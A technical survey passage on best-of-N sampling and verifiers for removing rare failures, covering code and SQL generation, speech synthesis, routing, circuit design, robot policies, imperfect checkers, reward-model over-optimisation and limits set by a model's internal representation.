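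On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, greedy decoding with a single prompt scored 50.8% on average, and this selector scored 63.6% with 25 sampled candidates. Shi and colleagues also applied the selector to one greedy output from each of 25 prompts with different worked examples, and it scored 62.1%. Random sampling therefore accounted for little of the gain, since changing the examples supplied enough variety.

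In the same experiments, choosing by agreement between results beat choosing by total or average log-likelihood from the same samples on all three benchmarks. Ranking by average log-likelihood got worse as the pool grew, because it favoured needlessly repetitive programs and a larger pool was more likely to contain one. Removing the programs that failed to run made likelihood much more useful. On Spider, the most likely query among those that ran without error beat the agreement rule at every pool size. A rough check that removes obvious failures can therefore make likelihood a good way to choose among the remaining candidates.

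Codex is now an old model, and these were short programs. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied selection on 300 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They told three repair systems where the fault was and had each produce ten patches per task. A single run solved 39.0% to 43.0% of tasks, depending on the system. At least one of the ten patches worked on 48.7% to 56.3% of tasks.

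The selectors in this study kept five of the ten patches, and a task counted as solved if any of the five worked. This is easier than choosing one patch, so the result doesn't give a share of the oracle gap comparable with the others. A language model used as a reranker still discarded every working patch on 3.6% to 4.7% of all tasks. For the Agentless system, keeping the last five patches generated solved 48.0% of tasks, while the language model's five solved 46.3%. For KGCompass, both methods solved 52.7%. The language model beat the last five only on the third system, ExpeRepair, by 44.0% to 41.0%, and keeping the first five patches solved more tasks there than either method.

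The pools were also much less varied than their size suggests. Zhao and colleagues grouped similar patches into families and found that the ten patches fell into only 1.68 to 1.83 families on average. Choosing patches from different families made the five more likely to include one from a family with a working patch. But on 3.4% to 4.4% of tasks, the selector chose from such a family and picked only variants that failed. A small difference between similar patches can therefore decide whether the repair works.

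## When does selection by an oracle remove rare failures?

Two software patches that differ by a few characters can have nearly the same likelihood even when only one repairs the program. Running the program's tests can distinguish them. An oracle can succeed where likelihood fails because its score depends on things the generator's probabilities may not reflect, such as what a program does when it runs, which words a finished recording contains or how long a complete route is.

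### What an oracle adds

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that if all of a system's checks depend only on the same evidence Z, the result can't be more reliable than the best possible decision from Z, however many checks the system combines. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal never adds information about its source. If Z is a candidate's log-likelihood, for example, no threshold or rescaling can separate a good candidate from a bad one with the same log-likelihood.

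The theorem also measures how much a check contributes. Let P be the probabilities of the check's verdicts on correct candidates, and Q their probabilities on incorrect ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

This divergence is the average increase in a correct candidate's log-odds of being correct. A check that accepts 99% of correct candidates and 1% of incorrect ones has a divergence of 4.5, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 90. A score with the same distribution for correct and incorrect candidates has a divergence of zero and doesn't help.

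A proof checker's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, and the generator had both, so the checker adds no new facts. But it performs a calculation whose result the generator's probabilities may not reflect, so the verdict can still provide information that the likelihood does not.

Choosing a candidate passes on very little of what an oracle could reveal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a limit for any choice among N fixed candidates. Let V be the verifier, treated as unknown in advance, C the list of candidates, K the position of the chosen one and C_K the chosen candidate itself. Then

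I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N

I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity. Once the list is known, the choice adds only the chosen candidate's position, which carries at most log₂ N bits for N candidates. Choosing one of eight candidates therefore conveys at most three bits. The limit doesn't apply to a system that also reports the scores, or to one whose designers earlier used correct answers to choose its settings.

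Removing rare failures takes even less information from the oracle. Suppose each draw fails independently 5% of the time, and a system returns its first draw unless the oracle rejects it, and then returns a second. The system returns the second draw in only 5% of cases, so the choice conveys at most 0.29 bits on average, and the generator has to supply the rest of the information in the output. The failure rate still drops from 5% to 0.25%.

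### How far selection moves the output distribution

The KL divergence between the selected outputs and single draws measures how much best-of-N changes the probabilities of the outputs, and it has a simple limit:

D(best-of-N ‖ generator) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The right-hand side is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.62 for N = 100. To derive it, we give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the total probability of the outputs with lower scores. If no outputs tie and each has a negligible probability, u is uniform for a single draw and has density N × u^(N−1) for the best of N. The divergence is the average of ln(N × u^(N−1)) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N.

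*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that this formula, which researchers often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The formula and the actual divergence can differ because real generators give some outputs substantial probability and scores can tie.

With a pass/fail oracle and rare failures, the bound is very loose. If the system picks at random among the passing candidates, selection moves probability from bad outputs to good ones and leaves the proportions among the good ones unchanged, so the divergence never exceeds −ln q. At q = 0.95 that limit is 0.051 for any N, while the bound is 0.64 at N = 4 and grows with N. Removing rare failures this way hardly changes the model's behaviour otherwise. At q = 0.01 the limit is 4.6, because the system must replace almost everything the generator usually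 produces.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4. This win rate is a poor measure of reliability. At q = 0.95, a selector that never returns a bad output beats a fresh draw only 5% of the time, because the fresh draw is usually good too.

### Speech synthesis: four models and three codecs

Asaria and colleagues directly tested whether sampling removes rare failures in four open speech models. The models' tokens come from three neural codecs, networks that convert sound into tokens and back. The researchers transcribed every recording with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and counted a recording as a catastrophic failure if it had fewer than 25 sound tokens, if its transcript had at most one word, or if its word error rate against the target text was above 50%. Their selector discards recordings that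 are silent or cut short and returns the remaining one with the lowest word error rate. A prompt fails at N only if all N candidates fail.

The main model, Llasa-1B, read 26 handwritten prompts that included long sentences and tongue-twisters. The failure rate was 26.9% with one draw, 15.4% with two, 3.8% with three and 0% with four. On 120 ordinary sentences from LibriSpeech, the rate was 5.8% with one draw, and no failures were observed with two.

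Observing no failures is weaker evidence than Asaria and colleagues suggest. They calculate 95% upper limits on the failure rate of 1.9% for the hard prompts and 0.8% for LibriSpeech by dividing 3 by the number of recordings (156 and 360). But a best-of-N failure counts once per prompt, and the rates on the hard set correspond to 7, 4, 1 and 0 prompts out of 26. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives upper limits of about 11.5% and 2.5%.

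The LibriSpeech results for all four models are more convincing together than individually. The last column gives the single-draw failure rate after further training on selected recordings.

| Model | Codec | One draw | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | One draw after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B | XCodec2 | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Orpheus-3B | SNAC | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| CSM-1B | Mimi | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
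| Llasa-3B | XCodec2 | 10.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 14.2% |

Llasa-3B is the exception. If its failures were equally likely on every sentence, two draws would reduce the failure rate to about 1.2% and three to 0.1%. The measured rates were much higher, so a few sentences must fail on most draws. The cause may be the test settings, because this model ran with a tighter limit on output length, and a sentence that doesn't fit within the limit fails on every draw. Asaria and colleagues therefore don't attribute the failures to the model's size.

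The hard set also leaves out prompts with numbers or dates and prompts with rare words. The measure is unreliable on numbers and dates, because a recogniser may write digits where the text has words. The method does badly on rare words, with only 2 of 10 prompts producing a faithful recording within three draws. A broader test that included both kinds of prompt had a single-draw failure rate of about 36%.

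Some of the apparent rare-word failures may be recognition errors. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested three recognisers on human recordings of LibriSpeech sentences. Each missed 30% to 33% of very rare words, those that occur less than about once in three million words. The paper then counted a synthesis error only if none of the three recognised the word in any of eight synthetic versions. For the synthesiser F5-TTS, this lowered the error rate on very rare words from 10.1% to 3.4%, and common words had no errors. Rare words were still the hardest, but by a smaller margin than a single recogniser would suggest. Borodin and colleagues did not rerun Llasa and have not yet tested their results with human listeners.

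### When the target text makes the check deployable

Asaria and colleagues call their best-of-N results an upper bound because the selector uses the target text. Such a selector would be a hindsight oracle in speech recognition, but a speech synthesiser receives the target text as input, so a system that reads given text aloud can use the selector on every request. Borodin and colleagues note that recent systems already keep the candidate that a recogniser transcribes most accurately. A voice assistant that generates speech directly can't do this, because it has no script to compare the speech with.

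Another reason "upper bound" is still a fair description is that the same recogniser selects and grades the recordings, so any mistake it makes in a recording's favour affects both steps. *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment* (Yu and Kang, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter, using three recordings per sentence from F5-TTS. When a Whisper model graded the selections, a selector from the Whisper family recovered 26.0% of the gap between a single draw and perfect selection, while one from the wav2vec 2.0 family recovered 7.9%. When a wav2vec 2.0 model did the grading, the Whisper selector recovered 18.2% and the wav2vec 2.0 selector 26.1%. A fair test therefore needs a different recogniser for grading, or human listeners.

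A recogniser's consistent errors can also waste computation. Borodin and colleagues considered sampling until their recogniser transcribed every word of the sentence correctly. Between 66% and 75% of sentences passed within two candidates. Among those that never passed, 69% to 80% contained a word that the recogniser missed in every synthetic version and in the human recording. Drawing more samples can't show whether the synthesiser said such a word correctly.

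### Carrying the gain into a single draw

Selection multiplies the compute needed for generation. To avoid this, Asaria and colleagues drew several candidates for each training prompt, kept the one the recogniser scored best and fine-tuned the generator on those recordings. On 156 recordings of the hard prompts, the failure rate with a single draw fell from 19.9% for the original Llasa-1B to 9.6% after fine-tuning. (The earlier figure of 26.9% for the original model comes from a smaller evaluation.) Fine-tuning kept about half of the improvement from selection without any checking at run time.

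Training on rejected recordings as well, using direct preference optimisation, gave 8.3%. The 1.3-point difference is well within the margin of error. Running the whole cycle three times, with new samples from the updated model each time, gave one or two failures in 78 recordings. That result is promising, but the researchers picked it out afterwards from many conditions.

The gain appeared only on hard prompts. On LibriSpeech, Llasa-1B showed no change, and the other two trained models got worse. The lack of improvement makes sense for a model that already fails on fewer than 1% of sentences, since its selected recordings are mostly ones it would have produced anyway. That reason doesn't explain the result for Llasa-3B, which had plenty of room to improve. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

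### Routing: an exact score and a narrow pool

For routing problems, the score is simple to calculate. In the travelling salesperson problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A system can add up the length of each candidate route and rank the candidates without error, though the length alone doesn't show how close a route is to the best one.

Selecting by an exact score helps only if the candidates differ. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of training identical networks on maps of 20 to 50 cities. One network learned to imitate routes from an optimal solver, and the other used reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for shorter routes. The reinforcement learning network gave shorter routes with greedy decoding, but the imitating network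 did better when the shortest of 128 sampled routes was kept.

Joshi and colleagues attributed this to how strongly each policy favours its first choice. Reinforcement learning had made the policy assign a very high probability to one next city at almost every step, even on maps larger than those in training. If a policy gives its first choice a probability of 0.999 at each of 50 steps, about 95% of its samples are the greedy route. They inferred that repeated samples would be very similar but did not report measuring the overlap. If they are right, training that improves the greedy output can leave an oracle with very few different routes to choose from.

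In *Simulation-guided Beam Search for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Choo, Kwon and colleagues (2022) found an even clearer limit of oracle selection when they tested a policy that plans delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. On maps with 100 stops, greedy routes were 1.29% longer than those of a specialised solver, and the best sampled routes were 0.64% longer. On maps with 200 stops, which the policy had never seen in training, greedy routes were 5.19% longer than the solver's and the best sampled routes were 6.48% longer. The selector ranked every route correctly, but the samples were mostly worse than the greedy route. Adding the greedy route to the pool would have guaranteed a result at least as good as greedy decoding.

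Using the route length earlier worked better. Choo and colleagues' method keeps several partial routes and extends each with the policy's most probable next stops. It then completes every extension greedily, measures the full routes and keeps the extensions that led to the shortest ones. On the 200-stop maps, this reduced the excess length to 3.68% and took nine minutes for 1,000 maps, compared with five hours for sampling. Best-of-N scores only complete routes, so it can't keep a good beginning and replace the poor choices that follow.

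### Circuit design with a simulator

*EXPLORE* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator in the same role. Its language model designs power converters, which are circuits that change one voltage into another. The user specifies the components, a target ratio of output to input voltage and a target efficiency, and the model proposes how to connect the components. A design succeeds if its simulated voltage ratio and efficiency are both within 0.01 of their targets.

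On 100 six-component targets chosen to be difficult, greedy decoding succeeded 12% of the time. Sampling up to 100 designs, simulating them and keeping the one closest to the target raised this to 33%. Beam search, which didn't use the simulator, reached 32%, though its voltage errors were larger on average. On 100 targets chosen at random, greedy decoding succeeded 37% of the time, beam search 51% and simulator selection 70%.

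As in routing, Zhou and colleagues got better results by using the simulator during construction. Their tree search extends a partial design, completes it, simulates the result and uses the score to decide which partial designs to explore next. With the same limit of 100 generations, it succeeded on 65% of the demanding targets. A version that ignored the generator's probabilities when choosing what to explore succeeded on only 31%, so the search depended on those probabilities as well as the simulator.

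Selection stops helping once circuits are large enough. With nine components, simulator selection succeeded on 9% of targets and tree search on 16%. With ten components, more than in any training circuit, every method scored zero. The simulator could still identify a good design, but the model produced none within 100 generations.

Simulating a design to check it also took far longer than generating it, at 10.18 seconds, or 4.10 when the system could reuse stored results, compared with an average of 0.19 seconds for generation. The tree search runs fewer simulations by automatically accepting any token with a probability of at least 0.99, since most such tokens only keep the circuit description in the right format.

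### Sixteen runs of the same robot scene

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested how many of a robot policy's failures come from random sampling. They used 24 simulated household tasks with 30 fixed scenes each and ran the policy 16 times on every scene, changing only its random seed. The share of scenes with at least one success rose from 64.3% with one run to 71.4% with four and 77.4% with 16.

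The other 22.6% of scenes failed in all 16 runs, far more than would have if every scene had the same 64.3% chance of success. The gain from oracle selection also varied widely by task. The success rate rose from 70% to 100% for turning off a tap and from 20% to 63.3% for setting up a coffee mug. It stayed at 63.3% for moving an object from the counter to the cabinet, so 11 of that task's 30 scenes failed in all 16 runs.

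These figures rely on hindsight, because a real robot can't undo a broken glass and try again. To get closer to a usable selector, Yuan and colleagues looked at single decisions. They restored the simulator to each of 48 recorded states, tried 16 candidate action sequences from each, and let the same policy finish the task. Picking a candidate at random led to success 68.9% of the time, and an oracle that knew the outcomes would have raised that to 79.2%.

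The whole difference came from six states, because in the other 42, all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed. Only 17.7% of candidates in the six mixed states succeeded. The policy also predicts an image of the result of each action, but none of three scores based on these predictions beat random choice over the 48 states. Six mixed states are too few to show that the scores are useless, though in a later test on 64 states they also recovered little of the gap.

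More varied candidates didn't help either. When the researchers chose four candidates whose movements differed as much as possible, the oracle's success rate was 72.9%, the same as for the first four candidates drawn.

### Conditions for removing rare failures

An oracle can remove rare failures from a frozen generator if four conditions hold:

1. A good candidate appears within a number of draws that the user can afford. Better scoring can't help with the ten-component circuits or the 11 cabinet scenes.
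2. The score measures what the user cares about. Comparing a transcript with the target text can catch missing words, but not the wrong voice or a flat delivery.
3. The score is available before the system has to act. A route's length is, but the outcome of a robot's movement isn't, unless the robot can safely try again or a simulator predicts the outcome well.
4. The checks cost less than the failures they prevent.

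The condition on cost is strict when failures are rare, because the system has to check every output to catch the few that fail. Suppose a draw costs g, a check costs v and a failure that reaches the user costs L. If each draw succeeds with probability q = 0.95, a system could check its first draw and, if that fails, return a second draw unchecked. This adds v + 0.05g to the average cost and reduces the average loss by 0.0475L, so the check has to cost less than about a twentieth of L. If only one draw in 1,000 fails, the check has to cost less than about a thousandth of L. A ten-second simulation easily meets that condition when a failure means building a converter that doesn't work.

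## What happens when the oracle is only approximate?

That cost calculation assumed a check that never errs. Most deployable checks do err, including unit tests and speech recognisers. Suppose a checker accepts a good candidate with probability t and a bad one with probability f, and the system returns a random candidate from those that pass. A draw is good and accepted with probability qt, and bad and accepted with probability (1 − q)f. Among answers that passed the check, the share that are right is therefore

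qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for a system that samples until a candidate passes. The expression doesn't depend on N. Drawing more candidates only makes it more likely that at least one passes, so if t is greater than f, the accuracy of best-of-N rises towards the value of this expression as N grows but never exceeds it.

A pass multiplies the odds of being right, q/(1 − q), by t/f, which is 19 when t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The last column of the table keeps t at 0.95 and gives the value of f that would allow 95% accuracy.

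| Success probability q | Accuracy ceiling | Average draws until one passes | f needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.7% | 1.1 | no check needed |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 7 | 0.56% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 17 | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 1.9% | 20 | 0.005% |

An imperfect checker is least reliable on inputs where the generator fails most often. When only 1% of candidates are good (q = 0.01), a perfect checker would need 100 draws on average to find a good one, but the imperfect checker stops after an average of 17, usually because it has accepted a bad candidate.

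This checker therefore helps much more when failures are spread evenly across inputs than when they are concentrated in a few. On the earlier test set where every input has q = 0.95, it can cut the failure rate from 5% to 0.28%. On the set where 950 inputs always succeed and 50 have q = 0.01, it can only cut the rate from 4.95% to 4.2%.

t and f can also vary between inputs. A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad candidates across a benchmark may accept far more on a hard problem, where the wrong answers are more convincing.

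### Graded scores

Many scorers give a number, which any threshold turns into a pass/fail check. Stricter thresholds lower both t and f, and plotting t against f over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Best-of-N with a graded score acts like a threshold that gets stricter as N grows, so its limiting accuracy depends on the ratio t/f at the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limit is the formula above with t/f replaced by the slope of the ROC curve at its origin. If some good candidates outscore every bad one, the limit is 100%.

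They also prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that bad candidates are relatively more common at some high scores than at lower ones. For example, suppose half of all draws are good, and the scorer ranks 1% of the bad candidates highest, then all the good ones, then the remaining bad ones. Best-of-N is then right when the pool contains a good candidate and none of the top-ranked bad ones. Its accuracy is 50% with one draw, 92% with four and 96% with eight, but it drops to 61% with 100 and below 1% with 1,000.

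An engineer couldn't detect this from the first eight draws. Dorner and colleagues show that, for any finite range of N, two scorers can have almost identical accuracy within the range, even though one tends to 0% and the other to 100% as N grows beyond it. (The result assumes that the scorer used so far doesn't itself tend to 100%.) Their experiments on GSM8K showed a milder case. When several language models scored Qwen3-1.7B's answers to one question, they gave nearly the same accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good scorers with few samples but differed with more.

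### Overestimation in larger pools

A noisy score is more likely to be too high if it is the highest of many. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a pool of n candidates, exactly one of which is good. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The good candidate's quality exceeds the others' by Δ.

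The good candidate gets one draw of noise, while the bad ones get n − 1 draws, and the luckiest of them sets the score to beat. On average, this best bad score exceeds the bad candidates' true quality by roughly

σ × √(2 ln(n − 1))

The bonus overtakes the gap Δ when n exceeds

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This limit is about 8 candidates if Δ = 2σ, 91 if Δ = 3σ and 2,980 if Δ = 4σ, so a small improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool. If Δ = σ for a single score, averaging nine scores with independent noise cuts σ to a third and raises the limit from about 3 candidates to 91. For moderate pools, the approximation sets the limit too low, because the largest of 100 noise values averages about 2.5σ, while the formula gives 3.0σ.

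The assumption of exactly one good candidate matters more. In ordinary best-of-N, the expected number of good candidates grows with the pool. If good and bad candidates' scores have the same normal noise, the ROC curve is concave, so by the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, accuracy never falls as N grows, but it can rise very slowly. With q = 0.01 and Δ = 2σ, the winner is more likely to be right than wrong only if its score is at least 3.3σ above the bad candidates' average, and only about one draw in 700 scores that high.

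Overestimation therefore makes more sampling harmful when the extra candidates are nearly all bad, or when bad candidates have noisier scores than good ones, but not on its own. In the second case, the highest scores belong almost entirely to bad candidates, and accuracy eventually tends to zero. Dalal and colleagues present their single good candidate as the worst case and the limit as conservative.

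The experiments used beam search over reasoning steps, with up to 16 candidates at each step. The scorer was a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps. On 5,975 questions, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral-7B, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the score was the generator's own perplexity, the same widening left accuracy flat for Qwen and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The theory predicts that a wide enough beam would lower accuracy with the process reward model too, but the experiments stopped at a width of four because of the computation required.

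An imperfect scorer has more chances to discard good solutions when it selects at every step. If a search keeps one partial solution at each of ten steps, and each time has a 5% chance of discarding all those that could still succeed, it ends with a workable solution only about 60% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) reduces this risk by keeping partial solutions that score well and differ from one another. It reports an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary search with the same scorer, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings.

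### Over-optimising a trained reward model

Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when selection raises a learned score while true quality falls. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the reward model's mean squared error over single draws is ε², its mean squared error over the selected outputs is therefore at most Nε², and its average error is at most ε√N.

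For a reward between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 with 100 draws. With 10,000 draws it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The same analysis includes a second source of loss, the chance that the pool contains no good output, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The best N balances the two. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow like √(Nε²) in some cases.

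Their remedy limits how far a high score can raise an output's probability. It selects by chance instead of always taking the maximum:

1. Draw N candidates, score them, and calculate a cutoff λ from the scores and a caution setting β.
2. Go through the candidates in turn and accept each with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), where r is its score and R is the highest possible score. Candidates below the cutoff have no chance.
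3. Return the first candidate accepted.

If the cutoff is 0.7, a candidate scoring 0.9 is only twice as likely to be accepted as one scoring 0.8, whereas best-of-N would always choose the 0.9 candidate over the other. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that very high scores are wrong. For a fixed β, the largest possible increase in an output's probability does not grow with N.

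This method would fix the failure in the earlier example, where 1% of the bad candidates get the top score. Suppose those candidates score 1, good ones 0.9 and other bad ones 0, with the cutoff at 0.5. The accepted candidate is then correct about 99% of the time, however large N is. But the method can't raise the accuracy limit of a pass/fail checker, because such a checker gives all passing candidates the same score and so the same chance of acceptance.

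In the experiments, best-of-N on GSM8K with OASST, a small reward model, first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew. The table shows the change in accuracy for the generator Phi-3-Mini, relative to a single draw, with a budget of 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.10% | +5.61% |
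| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.12% | +12.44% |

With the weakest reward model, selecting the best of 8,192 draws gave worse results than taking a single draw. Pessimistic selection avoided this loss but gained almost nothing, and with the two largest reward models the methods performed about equally well. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues report results for its best setting of β but keep N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller N might have avoided much of the loss.

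### Abstaining when nothing passes

A reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good enough. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) expanded the training data to include the option of rejecting both answers, so that a score above zero means "acceptable". They tested this on a small language model that continues film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judgment.

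As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the selected texts improved, but the number of unacceptable texts that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. Both can happen because extra draws improve results on easy inputs but give the checker more chances to accept a bad answer on hard ones. In the pass/fail formula with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, an input with q = 0.95 produces an accepted bad answer 0.25% of the time with one draw and 0.28% with 32. At q = 0.01, that rate rises from 5% to 72%.

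Abstaining should help most on inputs with q = 0, where refusing is the only correct response, but with a fixed threshold this benefit shrinks as the pool grows. The system abstains on such an input only if every candidate fails the check. If f = 0.05, this happens 95% of the time with one draw, 44% with 16 and 0.6% with 100, so with 100 draws the system almost always returns a wrong answer.

The threshold therefore has to rise with N. Rho and Lee collected scores on prompts where the generator rarely produced anything acceptable, and let F(s) be the share of those scores at or below s. They then chose the threshold τ for each N so that

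F(τ)^N = F(0)

With this threshold, the best of N candidates passes on a hard prompt no more often than a single candidate would with a threshold of zero. This lowers f to about f/N. The threshold rose from 0.260 at N = 4 to 0.748 at N = 32.

A version that drew up to two batches of 16 cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, but it also withheld far more acceptable texts, 548 instead of 74. Recall, the share of acceptable texts that passed, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Part of the 70% reduction in false acceptances came from returning fewer texts. Among those that passed, the share that were unacceptable fell by about half, from 12.0% to 5.7%. (These counts add up to 2,000 cases, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.)

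A stricter threshold raises the accuracy ceiling for the remaining answers only if it reduces f by a larger factor than t, as it evidently did here. If it halves both, the system answers less often, but the same fraction of its answers is wrong.

### Returning the most frequent winner

Best-of-N can be unreliable on a question even when it returns the right answer more often than any other. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics benchmark where a single draw from Qwen2.5-3B is right 30% of the time and best-of-N is right less than 80% of the time, even at large N. The ceiling formula implies that the reward model's ratio t/f at the highest scores is below about 9.

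The method estimates which final answer best-of-N is most likely to return, instead of running best-of-N once. From a pool of N answers, it draws thousands of smaller pools of size m at random, allowing repeats, and picks the highest-scoring answer in each. It then returns the final answer that wins most often. This takes no further generation. The size m must be much smaller than N, because at m = N the top-scoring answer appears in about 63% of the pools and wins in each of those, so the method would return the same answer as ordinary best-of-N. Setting m to √N worked well.

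With 128 answers per question, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. On MATH500, using Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, it scored 62.90%, compared with 51.55% for best-of-N. Much of that gain came from voting alone, since a plain majority vote without a reward model scored 60.65%. With Qwen2.5-3B and a different reward model, the method scored 69.95%, compared with 66.40% for plain voting and 63.95% for best-of-N.

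The method can exceed the pass/fail ceiling because it also uses agreement between answers. At q = 0.01, with the checker from the table, 16% of the answers that pass are right. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 different values, each value makes up about 4% of the passing answers, so the right answer wins the vote if the pool is large enough. In 1,000 draws, about ten right answers would pass on average, compared with two or three copies of each wrong one. But if all the wrong answers agree, they get 84% of the vote, and accuracy falls from 16% to almost zero. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't suit speech or open-ended prose.

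### Combining independent checks

Requiring a candidate to pass several checks can raise the ceiling much further. If k checks have the same t and f and make independent errors, a good candidate passes all of them with probability t^k and a bad one with probability f^k. Passing all k checks therefore multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by (t/f)^k. With t = 0.95, f = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 16% with one check to 78% with two and 98.6% with three. The average number of draws until a candidate passes also rises, from 17 to 87 and then 115.

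Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose each check still accepts 5% of bad candidates, but 1% of bad candidates are of a kind that every check accepts. If the remaining errors are independent, the ceiling with three checks is only 46%. Even if no check ever rejected a good candidate, adding more checks couldn't raise the ceiling above about 50%, because the bad candidates that every check accepts would be about as common as good ones.

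Asking the same model to score an answer several times reduces random noise but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. Joo and Klabjan also point out that a scorer's systematic errors may be similar for candidates with similar meanings. A second check therefore helps most when it can fail for different reasons than the first, for example when one check runs a program and the other proves a property of its code.

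## What if the failure lies in the model's representation?

Some inputs count towards the blind-spot floor because of the model's internal representation, which consists of hidden states. These are vectors that the network computes from the input and uses to calculate the next-token probabilities.

A representation can make good outputs rare or impossible in three ways. The network may compute the same hidden state for inputs that need different answers. The vocabulary may lack the tokens needed to express the right answer. Or the final layer, which turns hidden states into logits, may be unable to give the right token the highest probability.

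### Inputs that share a hidden state

If a speech synthesiser converts all text to lower case before processing it, "Email IT today" and "Email it today" reach the network as the same input, and the later layers cannot determine whether to read "it" as two letters or one word.

More generally, suppose m equally frequent inputs x₁, …, x_m lead to the same state h, and no output is acceptable for two of them. Let A_i be the set of acceptable outputs for x_i. The generator's probabilities depend on the input only through h, so the success probability for x_i is q_i = p(A_i|h). The sets don't overlap, so their probabilities under this one distribution add up to at most 1:

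q₁ + … + q_m = p(A₁|h) + … + p(A_m|h) ≤ 1

The average success probability per draw is therefore at most 1/m, and no change to the layers after h can raise this limit.

Likelihood ranking has the same limit at every N. The candidates and their scores depend on the input only through h, so the selected output has the same distribution for all m inputs. The probabilities that it falls in A₁, …, A_m again add up to at most 1. The same argument applies to greedy decoding, consensus and any other selector that doesn't use the original input.

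An oracle can do better because its selection depends on the original input. The generator samples from m possible answers without information about which one is needed, and the oracle selects the right answer if it appears among the samples. If each answer has probability 1/m, all N draws fail with probability (1 − 1/m)^N.

| Draws | m = 2, likelihood fails at least | m = 2, oracle fails | m = 20, likelihood fails at least | m = 20, oracle fails |
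|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 95% | 81% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.002% | 95% | 44% |
| 100 | 50% | effectively 0 | 95% | 0.6% |

With two inputs per state, an oracle choosing among a few draws removes nearly all the failures, even though likelihood ranking can never get the failure rate below 50%. With 20 inputs per state, the oracle still has no correct draw to choose 44% of the time after 16 draws, and it needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of success.

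The oracle's average failure rate is lowest when all the answers are equally probable, because (1 − q)^N is convex in q. If the generator gives one of the 20 answers a probability of 0.81 and each of the others 0.01, perfect selection from 16 draws fails 81% of the time, compared with 44% when the probabilities are equal.

Such groups can produce rare failures too. Suppose 5% of all inputs belong to groups of 20, and the generator always succeeds on all other inputs. Likelihood ranking then leaves a failure rate of at least 4.75%, while an oracle with 16 draws can reduce it to 2.2%.

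A similar limit applies even when the hidden states are not identical. If no set of outputs differs in probability by more than d between two inputs, then q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1 + d. With d = 0.1, the average success probability is at most 55%. It is unclear how often trained generators confuse inputs to this degree.

### Answers that the vocabulary cannot express

A vocabulary that includes every character can express any text. Sounds and shapes are continuous, so a tokenizer must approximate them with a limited set of codes, which a decoder turns back into a sound or shape. If no sequence of codes decodes to an acceptable output, q is exactly 0, and an oracle fails at every N.

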